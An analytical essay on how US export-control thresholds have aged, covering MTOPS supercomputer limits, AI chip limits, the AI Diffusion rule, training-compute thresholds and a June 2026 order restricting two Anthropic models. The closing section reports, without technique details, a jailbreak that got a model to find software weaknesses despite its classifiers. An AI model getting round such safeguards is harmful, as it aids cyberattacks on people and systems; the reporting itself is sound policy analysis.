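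Two Republican senators, Fred Thompson and John Warner, agreed that the armed forces should adopt technology faster but opposed ending the controls because they thought this would give other countries the means to catch up. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), an industry alliance of 16 companies and associations, supported many of the commission's proposals.

The Pentagon preferred to control software, and at a White House briefing in January 2001 a reporter asked why software would be easier to stop at a border than crates of computers. According to the transcript, *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), the software in question consisted of large, specialised programs that were not sold in shops, most of them based on classified data and already controlled. Podesta said the government did not plan to extend those controls to other software.

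The Pentagon planned to spend more on technical protection, and was considering software that would run on only one type of machine or destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. This was closer to a requirement to protect software than to a limit on sales.

Protecting American software is worthwhile, but it is a poor substitute for denying other countries the computers. A Russian weapons laboratory could still run its own software, based on its own nuclear tests, on a cluster of imported machines. Protection would do more against a country that had no such software and hoped to steal it.

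### GAO's list of alternatives

GAO collected twelve ideas from government laboratories, officials and the industry. It did not test whether any of them was feasible.

| Idea | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a licence for computers with, say, eight or more | Experts disagree on what counts as one processor |
| Measure power | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Equally fast computers can get different scores |
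| Use a benchmark | Time a standard program | The result changes with the operating system |
| Index to sales | Base the limit on chips already in mass production | The data may be unreliable |
| Index to the "Top 500" | Control computers fast enough to join a public list of the world's 500 most powerful | Small machines stay free, and buyers can link them |
| Tag and monitor | Fit a device that reports on the computer after delivery | The user must cooperate and could tamper with it |
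| Rate attainable performance | Count the processors a computer could hold, not just those installed | Users can still link computers |
| Match the limit to clusters | Raise it to 50,000–70,000 MTOPS | Clusters remain available |
| Control software | Restrict key programs | Sensitive programs are already controlled, and mass-market ones can't be |
| Control network equipment | Restrict the switches and cards that link computers | Many countries make them |
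| Control by bandwidth | Restrict computers with very fast links between processor and memory | Ordinary clusters remain free |
| Prepare countermeasures | Plan for rivals that have fast computers | Nothing stops them getting the computers |

Most of these ideas were ways to rate or watch a single computer, so they would have failed for the same reason MTOPS did. Only the idea of controlling network equipment directly targeted the building of clusters, and it would have required the agreement of every country that made the equipment.

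Controlling computers by bandwidth was probably the most promising idea, because officials would stop trying to control clusters and focus on the specialised machines that clusters could not replace. Industry experts estimated the market for these machines at about 300 a year, few enough for officials to examine each sale. But a Defense Department office was still reviewing the idea and gave GAO no further details.

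The White House soon adopted something like the eighth idea. It explained the 85,000 MTOPS limit announced in January 2001 as the performance that relatively unskilled people could easily get by networking uncontrolled computers. Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch said this was equivalent to 32 Pentium III processors. Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* gives a rating of about 2,630 MTOPS for the fastest Pentium III. Multiplying that by 32 gives about 84,000, so the limit seems to come from the kind of simple addition that GAO had called inaccurate a month earlier.

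### The repeal that failed

When President Clinton announced the new limit, he said that his administration "would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware exports". Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote to members of Congress that his department had looked hard for another way to control hardware and found none feasible. His letter appears in a collection of favourable quotations, CCRE's *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, but officials said much the same at the White House briefing.

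According to Reinsch, government lawyers understood the 1997 act to require a limit, in MTOPS, on exports to Tier 3. The President could raise the limit, but only Congress could remove the requirement. Ten days before leaving office, he recommended that Congress do so.

Senator Thompson argued against repeal in March 2001, in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). He said the country was "flying blind" because there had been no independent assessment of how the higher limits affected security. He also pointed out that Tier 3 accounted for less than 10% of foreign sales, so the industry had little to lose. He asked why, if computers really were impossible to control, they should not be sold to Syria and Libya as well.

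An embargo applies to every computer, so it does not need a number that separates dangerous machines from harmless ones. Some computers may still get through, but the rule doesn't become out of date when desktops get faster. Thompson had a stronger case when he asked for an independent assessment. Senator Robert Bennett, who favoured looser rules, replied that France, Japan, Germany and China itself were making chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control. But he too welcomed GAO's work.

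In 2001, bills in both chambers would have repealed the computer provisions, but neither became law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives rejected another repeal attempt by 207 votes to 217. GAO also proposed a panel of experts, but eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

Meanwhile, the Bush administration loosened the rules on processors. In early 2001, exporting a single processor above 6,500 MTOPS could require a licence even when exporting a whole server built from such processors did not. In January 2003, the government removed the licence requirement for general-purpose microprocessors of any speed sold to civilian buyers in China and Russia. Sales to military buyers there still required a licence, as did sales to buyers in countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

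The limit on complete computers stayed in place. A civilian company in China could import as many fast processors as it liked, but an American manufacturer that assembled them into one large computer might need a licence to sell it to the same company. The new rule removed one of the few remaining obstacles to building such computers in China.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

The Wassenaar members agreed on adjusted peak performance (APP) in December 2005, and the United States began setting its limits in weighted teraflops (WT) the following April.

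Supporters of a limit in teraflops had argued that computers that fast were few enough for officials to track. Critics replied that this only replaced one measure of speed with another. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the fastest computer in early 2005 ran at 92 teraflops. The new American limit for Tier 3 was still far lower, at 0.75 WT, which ordinary processors reach at 2.5 teraflops.

The change of formula also greatly raised the limit for ordinary servers. A shared-memory server could contain at most 39 of the Itanium 2 processors described earlier under the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS, but 390 under the new limit of 0.75 WT. A Cray X1E, which used vector processors, reached the new limit with fewer than 50.

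Some of this tenfold increase was a correction, since CTP had overstated the power of ordinary processors compared with vector ones. But governments could have corrected this by giving vector processors more weight and keeping the limit for other computers roughly where it was. Anyone comparing only the two limits, 190,000 MTOPS and 0.75 WT, would have had trouble seeing how much the rules had loosened.

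The new formula addressed the first complaint about MTOPS, but it kept the old rule on standard networks, so clusters of small machines remained outside the limit.

### Did the United States abandon the controls?

The United States dropped MTOPS but kept a limit on computer performance and continued to raise it routinely, even though most of its officials had lost faith in limits on hardware. People often say, mistakenly, that the country gave up controlling computers once clustering had made the controls useless.

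Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a copy of a government rule, describes an increase that the Wassenaar members agreed to in December 2009. The Obama administration reported it to Congress in February 2011, and BIS's *License Exception APP (Section 740.7 of the EAR)* dates the amended levels to June 2011. Exporters could therefore wait a year and a half for a relaxation that governments had already accepted.

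The next increases came more quickly. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) raised the limit in July 2012, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again in September 2016. Both followed reports to Congress. The 2016 rule still cited the defence act that President Clinton had signed in 1997 and later tried to have repealed, even though MTOPS, the measure named in that act, had gone out of use ten years earlier.

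The limit for complete computers rose to 70 WT in about 2021 and apparently hasn't changed since. That is 93 times the 2006 limit. An ordinary server processor that performs three trillion 64-bit operations a second has an APP of 0.9 WT, so a manufacturer could put 77 of them in one computer and stay below the limit.

The old system's separate limits for civilian and military buyers ended in 2000, and Tier 2 ended in 2001. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the section of its regulations on high-performance computers. It also removed two sets of controls from some computer entries, one specific to high-performance machines and the other meant to slow the spread of missiles.

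Other parts are still recognisable. In May 2024, BIS regulations still sorted destinations into Tiers 1 and 3 and allowed sales under a licence exception, now named after APP. BIS guidance also covers licences for high-performance computers and the certificates that Chinese buyers must provide. Embargoed countries still face much stricter rules, whatever the computer's speed.

The regulations also control know-how, with separate limits. For nationals of some Tier 1 countries working in the United States, the licence exception for deemed exports covers technology for developing or producing computers of up to 175 WT and for using computers of up to 500 WT. An American company may therefore need a licence to let a foreign engineer help design a computer above 175 WT.

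These rules have long affected little trade. *High Performance Computers* records 32 computer licences in fiscal year 2001, worth $96.9 million, compared with 247 the year before. In fiscal year 2004, American companies applied for licences to send China $35 million of computer equipment, technology and software. In calendar year 2004, they exported $780 million of computers and components there.

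The limit can still matter to a buyer who wants one very large machine with the manufacturer's own network and support, which Los Alamos had considered the hard part to replace. It has very little effect on a buyer willing to link ordinary servers, though the separate controls on AI chips that began in 2022 may well apply.

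## Have the limits set for AI chips and training runs aged in the same way?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Unlike the MTOPS rules, which had applied mainly to complete computers, the new rules control the chips themselves, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules by buying the parts and assembling its own computer.

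The chip limits needed revising within a year. In January 2025 the government also set a limit for AI models, measured by training compute, but it never came into force.

### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

The main measure for chips is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the limit in 2022. Many AI chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so their TPP is the same at either length. CTP and APP had both treated shorter numbers differently.

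TPP is a theoretical maximum, like both older measures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that the calculation assumes all the data is already inside the processor and memory never slows the processor down.

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached a second limit, 600 gigabytes a second for its interconnect, the links through which it communicates with other chips. Officials added this limit because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. They hoped to make large clusters impractical while still letting American companies sell slower chips.

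Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second or less and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could also understate a chip's interconnect speed, or make the speed adjustable after the sale. Chinese buyers reportedly did something similar in 1997 by upgrading their computers after delivery.

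The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In fact it had taken the government a year to close the gap. In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect limit and added a measure called performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

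The revised limits, as BIS restated them in January 2025, divide chips into two groups, and the government has generally treated the first group more strictly.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,800 or more | any |
| First | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

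The density limit is meant to catch small chips that are as advanced as large ones. Suppose a manufacturer has a chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800, which gives it a density of 6. If it splits the design into three smaller chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so all three are still in the first group. If it splits the design into four, each has a TPP of 1,200 and falls outside the limits. A buyer can still cluster chips that fall outside the limits, but they have to be much smaller.

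Nvidia responded to the new limits with more chips for China, including the H20 and a cut-down gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090D. The H20's reported speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400.

The revised limits still did not cover memory. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and the H20 had plenty of fast memory for its modest TPP. In December 2024 the government began to control high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor. CSIS says this memory can deliver data at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory. MTOPS never included memory speed, so officials noticed the omission sooner with AI chips.

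The chip limits thus went out of date faster than the MTOPS limits. The 2023 and 2024 revisions tightened the chip limits because companies had found ways to comply and still supply China, whereas the MTOPS limits were loosened to keep up with ordinary computers.

### Ordinary processors reach the limit

The chip limits have also started to age in the way the supercomputer limits did. CSET examined more than 900 chip products and found that the limits covered some general-purpose processors that BIS probably never meant to control. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need advance notice to the government before export to China. Three processors from a smaller company, Tachyum, and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence.

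Designers had added units for multiplying grids of numbers, the main operation in AI, so that a server could run an AI model without a separate AI chip. TPP counts these units even if the customer wants the processor for payroll.

This resembles the position of the Power Mac G4 under MTOPS. The exporter's duty is also similar, although BIS (2025) requires at least 25 days' notice instead of ten. CSET also found that exporters were unsure how to rate these processors, such as whether to use the normal clock speed or the temporary boosted one.

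The problem was still small when CSET studied it. Few processors had reached the limits, and most of those had entered volume production only in 2024. CSET expected the share to grow, and thought that American companies would respond by disabling the new AI units in processors for China. This is a simple remedy because a server processor can still be good without those units. Desktop makers had no such remedy under MTOPS, since slowing a general-purpose computer's arithmetic makes it a worse computer.

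### Does MTOPS foretell failure?

James Lewis, a technology analyst who once worked on export policy at the Commerce Department, argues in *H200* that the limits for AI chips have aged in the same way as the supercomputer limits, which were set in MTOPS. He identifies three problems with the MTOPS limits: buyers could combine chips below the limit, officials had to keep changing the limit as chips improved, and the rules encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects chip controls to leave China with stronger AI and chip industries, and he thinks the United States would do better to capture the market.

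He also cites encryption and drones. The United States restricted encryption exports until 1999, and he says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until then. It refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then developed its own and became a competitor. He concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but says these effects are too small to justify the damage the controls do.

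Lewis is right that the limits need constant revision. He is also right about combining chips, but the cost has changed. In 2000, linking ordinary computers added little to their price. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A company limited to H20s would need roughly six times as many chips, plus the space, power and networking to run them. CSIS calls the use of many weaker chips "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". A wealthy company can pay for that, but it gets less computing power for the same money.

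MTOPS failed largely because anyone could buy fast processors, most of them American and uncontrolled. The best reply to Lewis is that the makers of advanced AI chips, by contrast, depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. According to CSIS, three manufacturers, two South Korean and one American, made practically all high-bandwidth memory in 2023. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict the machines that a Chinese factory would need to make such chips itself, a kind of control that the 1990s rules lacked.

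That reply was strong but incomplete. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. The chip's manufacturer had used older equipment and repeated exposures to print finer patterns. CSIS regards this as part of a pattern of underestimating China. But making a phone processor does not show that a factory can produce large AI chips in quantity.

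Lewis's third reason is the hardest to test, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and nobody knows how much it would have spent on one without the controls. But CSET expected restrictions on ordinary processors to push Chinese buyers towards Chinese designs, because they would fear losing access to American ones.

### Selling the H200 to China

On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far ahead of the H20.

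Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, describe the conditions for selling the chips to China. An exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. The exporter must also identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to collect a 25% tariff.

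Limits had usually been raised because the hardware was already widely available, but this one was raised when China could not get chips like the H200 in large numbers elsewhere. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy almost a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The government was relaxing a control that still had an effect, in the hope that Chinese companies would keep depending on American chips.

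That hope is close to Lewis's advice to capture the market. Early signs were discouraging, as Beijing approved imports selectively and reportedly required some buyers to buy Chinese chips too. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales would help China train advanced models in the short term without changing its plans to replace American technology. This weakens Lewis's case somewhat, because if China builds its own industry whether or not the United States sells to it, the controls can't be the main reason it does so.

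The licences also bring back an enforcement problem from the 1990s. The exporter has to find out who the buyer is, as Silicon Graphics and Sun had to then, and officials still have little power to check what happens to a chip inside China.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. This was a minor issue in the 1990s, but it is now a normal way to train a model. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such rentals under export control law. Officials have discussed extra checks on rentals above some amount of computing. Participants in Tang and Tran's working group pointed out that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. A threshold that low would affect many more researchers and ordinary businesses, and cloud companies would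 have to compare activity across accounts to find jobs that belonged together. This is the clustering problem again, although a cloud company has records of who used what.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework extended the chip controls to the whole world and, for the first time, required licences to export model weights.

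The limit for models was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS considered training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since repealed, had also used a compute threshold.

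A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. One common method for language models is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers in the model that each calculation uses, and the tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. Counting from the hardware instead, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed would take about a month.

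The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and analysts called tiers.

| Group | Some members | AI chips | Closed weights above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Mostly no licence needed | Mostly no licence needed |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | National caps | Licence normally refused, except for storage by companies from the first group |
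| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

India and Israel, which the 1996 rules had put in Tier 3, were now in the middle group. Companies from first-group countries could keep controlled weights in a middle-group country only in facilities that met security standards. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It placed no new restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet.

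The national caps on chips would have aged in an unusual way, allowing fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. Each country in the middle group could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, with separate allowances for small orders and approved data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* equates that to about 50,000 H100s, 22,000 of the newer B200s, or 13,000 of the still newer GB300s. It estimates that by 2027 the cap would have allowed only about 6,400 of the latest chips.

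The cap on computing was fixed, but advanced AI developers would have used much more computing each year, so a country held to the cap would have fallen further behind. CSIS thought such countries might turn to open-weight models or look for suppliers outside American control.

### Open-weight models in the rule

The rule did not apply to open-weight models, because American export law does not usually control published information. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the limit to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese army.

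The exemption left a large gap for developers who were willing to publish their weights. But many of the best models came from companies that earn their money by keeping their weights private, and those companies will not publish them just to avoid an application form. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, therefore goes a bit too far when it argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic".

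The rule also tied its limit to open-weight models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models" were not controlled, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If anyone had released a very powerful open-weight model, every weaker closed model would have become exempt.

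This would have adjusted the limit for foreign availability automatically, as soon as somebody published a model, without the forecasts and waiting periods that MTOPS had needed. It seems a clear improvement, since there is little point in restricting the sale of a model weaker than one people can download for free.

But officials would have had to decide what "less powerful" meant. If they compared training compute, as the reasoning about proxies suggests, an open-weight model trained very efficiently might have outperformed closed models that were still subject to controls. If they compared performance, they would have had to choose which tests to use, because one model may be better at programming and another at biology. The rule's reach would then have depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.

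Companies were supposed to comply with most of the AI Diffusion rule from 15 May 2025, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said that a notice in the Federal Register would make the rescission formal. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) records that BIS also promised a replacement. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models by name.

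The 10²⁶ limit therefore shows only how officials designed such a control and that a new administration could drop it within four months. It provides no evidence about whether the control would have worked.

### Compute thresholds still in law

Thresholds of this kind remain in laws unrelated to exports. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

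California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

These laws don't restrict whom a developer may supply. If a threshold becomes outdated, a company with a fairly harmless model may have to write reports about it, which is a nuisance but doesn't stop it from selling to foreign customers. An outdated threshold can also miss a dangerous model, and that mistake is as serious in a safety law as in an export control.

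### How a training limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. The table shows three rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
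|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, or fell close to threefold a year. Its range was five to fourteen months, or about fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. Later work from the institute, which placed models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, suggested faster progress, closer to sixfold a year.

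The uncertainty is large. After three years, the compute needed is 37 times higher at the slowest rate in the table than at the fastest. The estimates also measure general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall at a different rate. Some improvements seem to help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a developer with few chips would not get the full benefit.

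Even at the middle estimate of threefold a year, a training limit falls as far behind in three years as the MTOPS licence level for civilian buyers in China and Russia did in the six years after 1996.

The chips are also improving. CSIS cites an Epoch estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, or roughly triples in three years. Combined with a 27-fold fall in the compute needed, this would mean that a capability that took a month on 100,000 chips in 2025 could take a month on about 1,200 new chips in 2028. A country that couldn't assemble the first cluster might assemble the second quite easily, so the chip controls would become somewhat less effective too.

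A fixed limit also covers more models as training runs grow. In early 2025, the 10²⁶ limit was about ten times the compute used to train well-known models such as GPT-4, according to CSIS, and *The Open Weight Paradox* puts it at roughly twice the compute of the largest models then in existence. BIS wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year". If a developer's largest run was half the limit and the size of its runs quadrupled every year, it would have reached the limit in six months. After a few years the limit would cover many routine models.

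Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the limit over time. That would keep the rule focused on the most advanced models, but it would also stop controlling models with capabilities that had worried officials in 2025. To keep controlling those capabilities, BIS would have had to lower the limit, so no single limit could do both. In the example above, the developer's largest run after three years would use 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴, nearly 900 times less than the largest run.

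MTOPS had a milder version of this problem, and officials chose to follow the market, so they only ever raised the limit.

### Ways round a training limit

Three techniques could do to a training limit what clustering did to MTOPS.

The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model doesn't have to repeat all of the stronger one's training, so its own training compute can be much lower. SiliconANGLE reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using distillation to train Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. SiliconANGLE found no evidence that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models people suspected it of distilling.

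A regulator could try to add the stronger model's training compute to the new model's total. But the new model's developer may not know that figure, and a developer that used the outputs without permission is unlikely to report them. Unlike clustering, distillation requires somebody to first build a stronger model and let others use it, and that model's owner can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

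Another way to stay below a training limit is to start from an existing model and train it further. A developer who downloads an open-weight model benefits from its original training without having to repeat it, and may stay far below the limit if the law counts only the new training. California's law deals with this by adding later training to the original total.

The AI Diffusion rule treated a controlled model as still controlled after someone abroad modified it. It also let approved data centre operators fine-tune such a model outside the allied countries, as long as this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. Although the rule was reasonably strict, this left room for a lot of further training. For a model right at the limit, 25% is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than CSIS's figure for the whole training of GPT-4.

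A developer can also improve a model's results by using more computing each time the model is run. The model can work through a problem at length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. None of this adds to its training compute, so a model below the limit may match the results of a larger one. However, the user has to pay for the extra computing each time, and a government that wanted to use such a model widely would need many chips. Chip controls still help here because they restrict that hardware.

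The largest models often benefit from all three techniques too, so they don't necessarily close the gap with the leading developers, but they make training compute a poor way to rank models. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had apparently got better returns from additional training of a smaller model than from another very large initial run. The company does not publish these figures, and Epoch expected later models to use more compute again.

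If the estimate is right, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have controlled GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model. CTP had the same kind of flaw, and the weights in APP could correct most of it because a processor's type is visible in its design. A regulator who wanted to weight training compute by the quality of the data and methods would need the information AI companies keep most secret, and would still have to test the finished model to check the weighting.

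## What happened when the government controlled AI models by name?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, without setting any threshold. It wrote to their developer, Anthropic, and named the models.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and automatic filters called classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

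### Eighteen days in June

The letter reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after the release. According to Bloomberg, in Business Standard, the company needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in London, a foreign student in Boston and some of Anthropic's staff.

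Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because it is easier to approve a short list of known organisations than the general public.

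Lutnick withdrew the order for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic had made in return, from a letter Reuters had seen. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

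### What the letters said and what the press reported

The 12 June letter gave no reason for the order and, according to Gizmodo, did not mention cybersecurity. The later letters referred to safeguards and "diversion risks" (the risk that the wrong users would get the models), but Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

The explanation comes from Anthropic, the press and a former official. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency were also worried.

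*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, described it. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Amazon was a credible witness because it was a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to damage it.

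Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, the company wrote that it had seen the technique find only a few minor weaknesses, all already known. It called the order disproportionate for a product used by hundreds of millions of people and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

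Anthropic later tested other models on the cases in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to lose, but they are specific enough for others to check. If the results are right, the reported technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. They don't rule out that somebody could have developed the technique into a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 can do, and officials may have feared this. Anthropic expects somebody to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it suspects that no developer can currently prevent this. If so, that fear alone can't explain why the order applied to only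 one developer.

As a modest remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Some people suspected a political motive for the order. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities in the same way. However, on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order rather than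 a request.

### The legal grounds

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
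- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order very well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 applies to a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The government could answer that a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada, and that Anthropic had no way to tell. The worry is reasonable, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service with a military use.

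On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they said the 2018 act required. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked for the evidence of a risk involving military intelligence.

### Is using a model an export?

The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States through the rule on deemed exports. The argument for applying that rule is fairly strong for an engineer who works directly with the model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warned that a control on staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

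It is much harder to argue that a customer receives an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies had relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website.

The government's best reply is probably that selling Fable's answers gives away some of the technology, because of distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a conversation with a model a controlled release.

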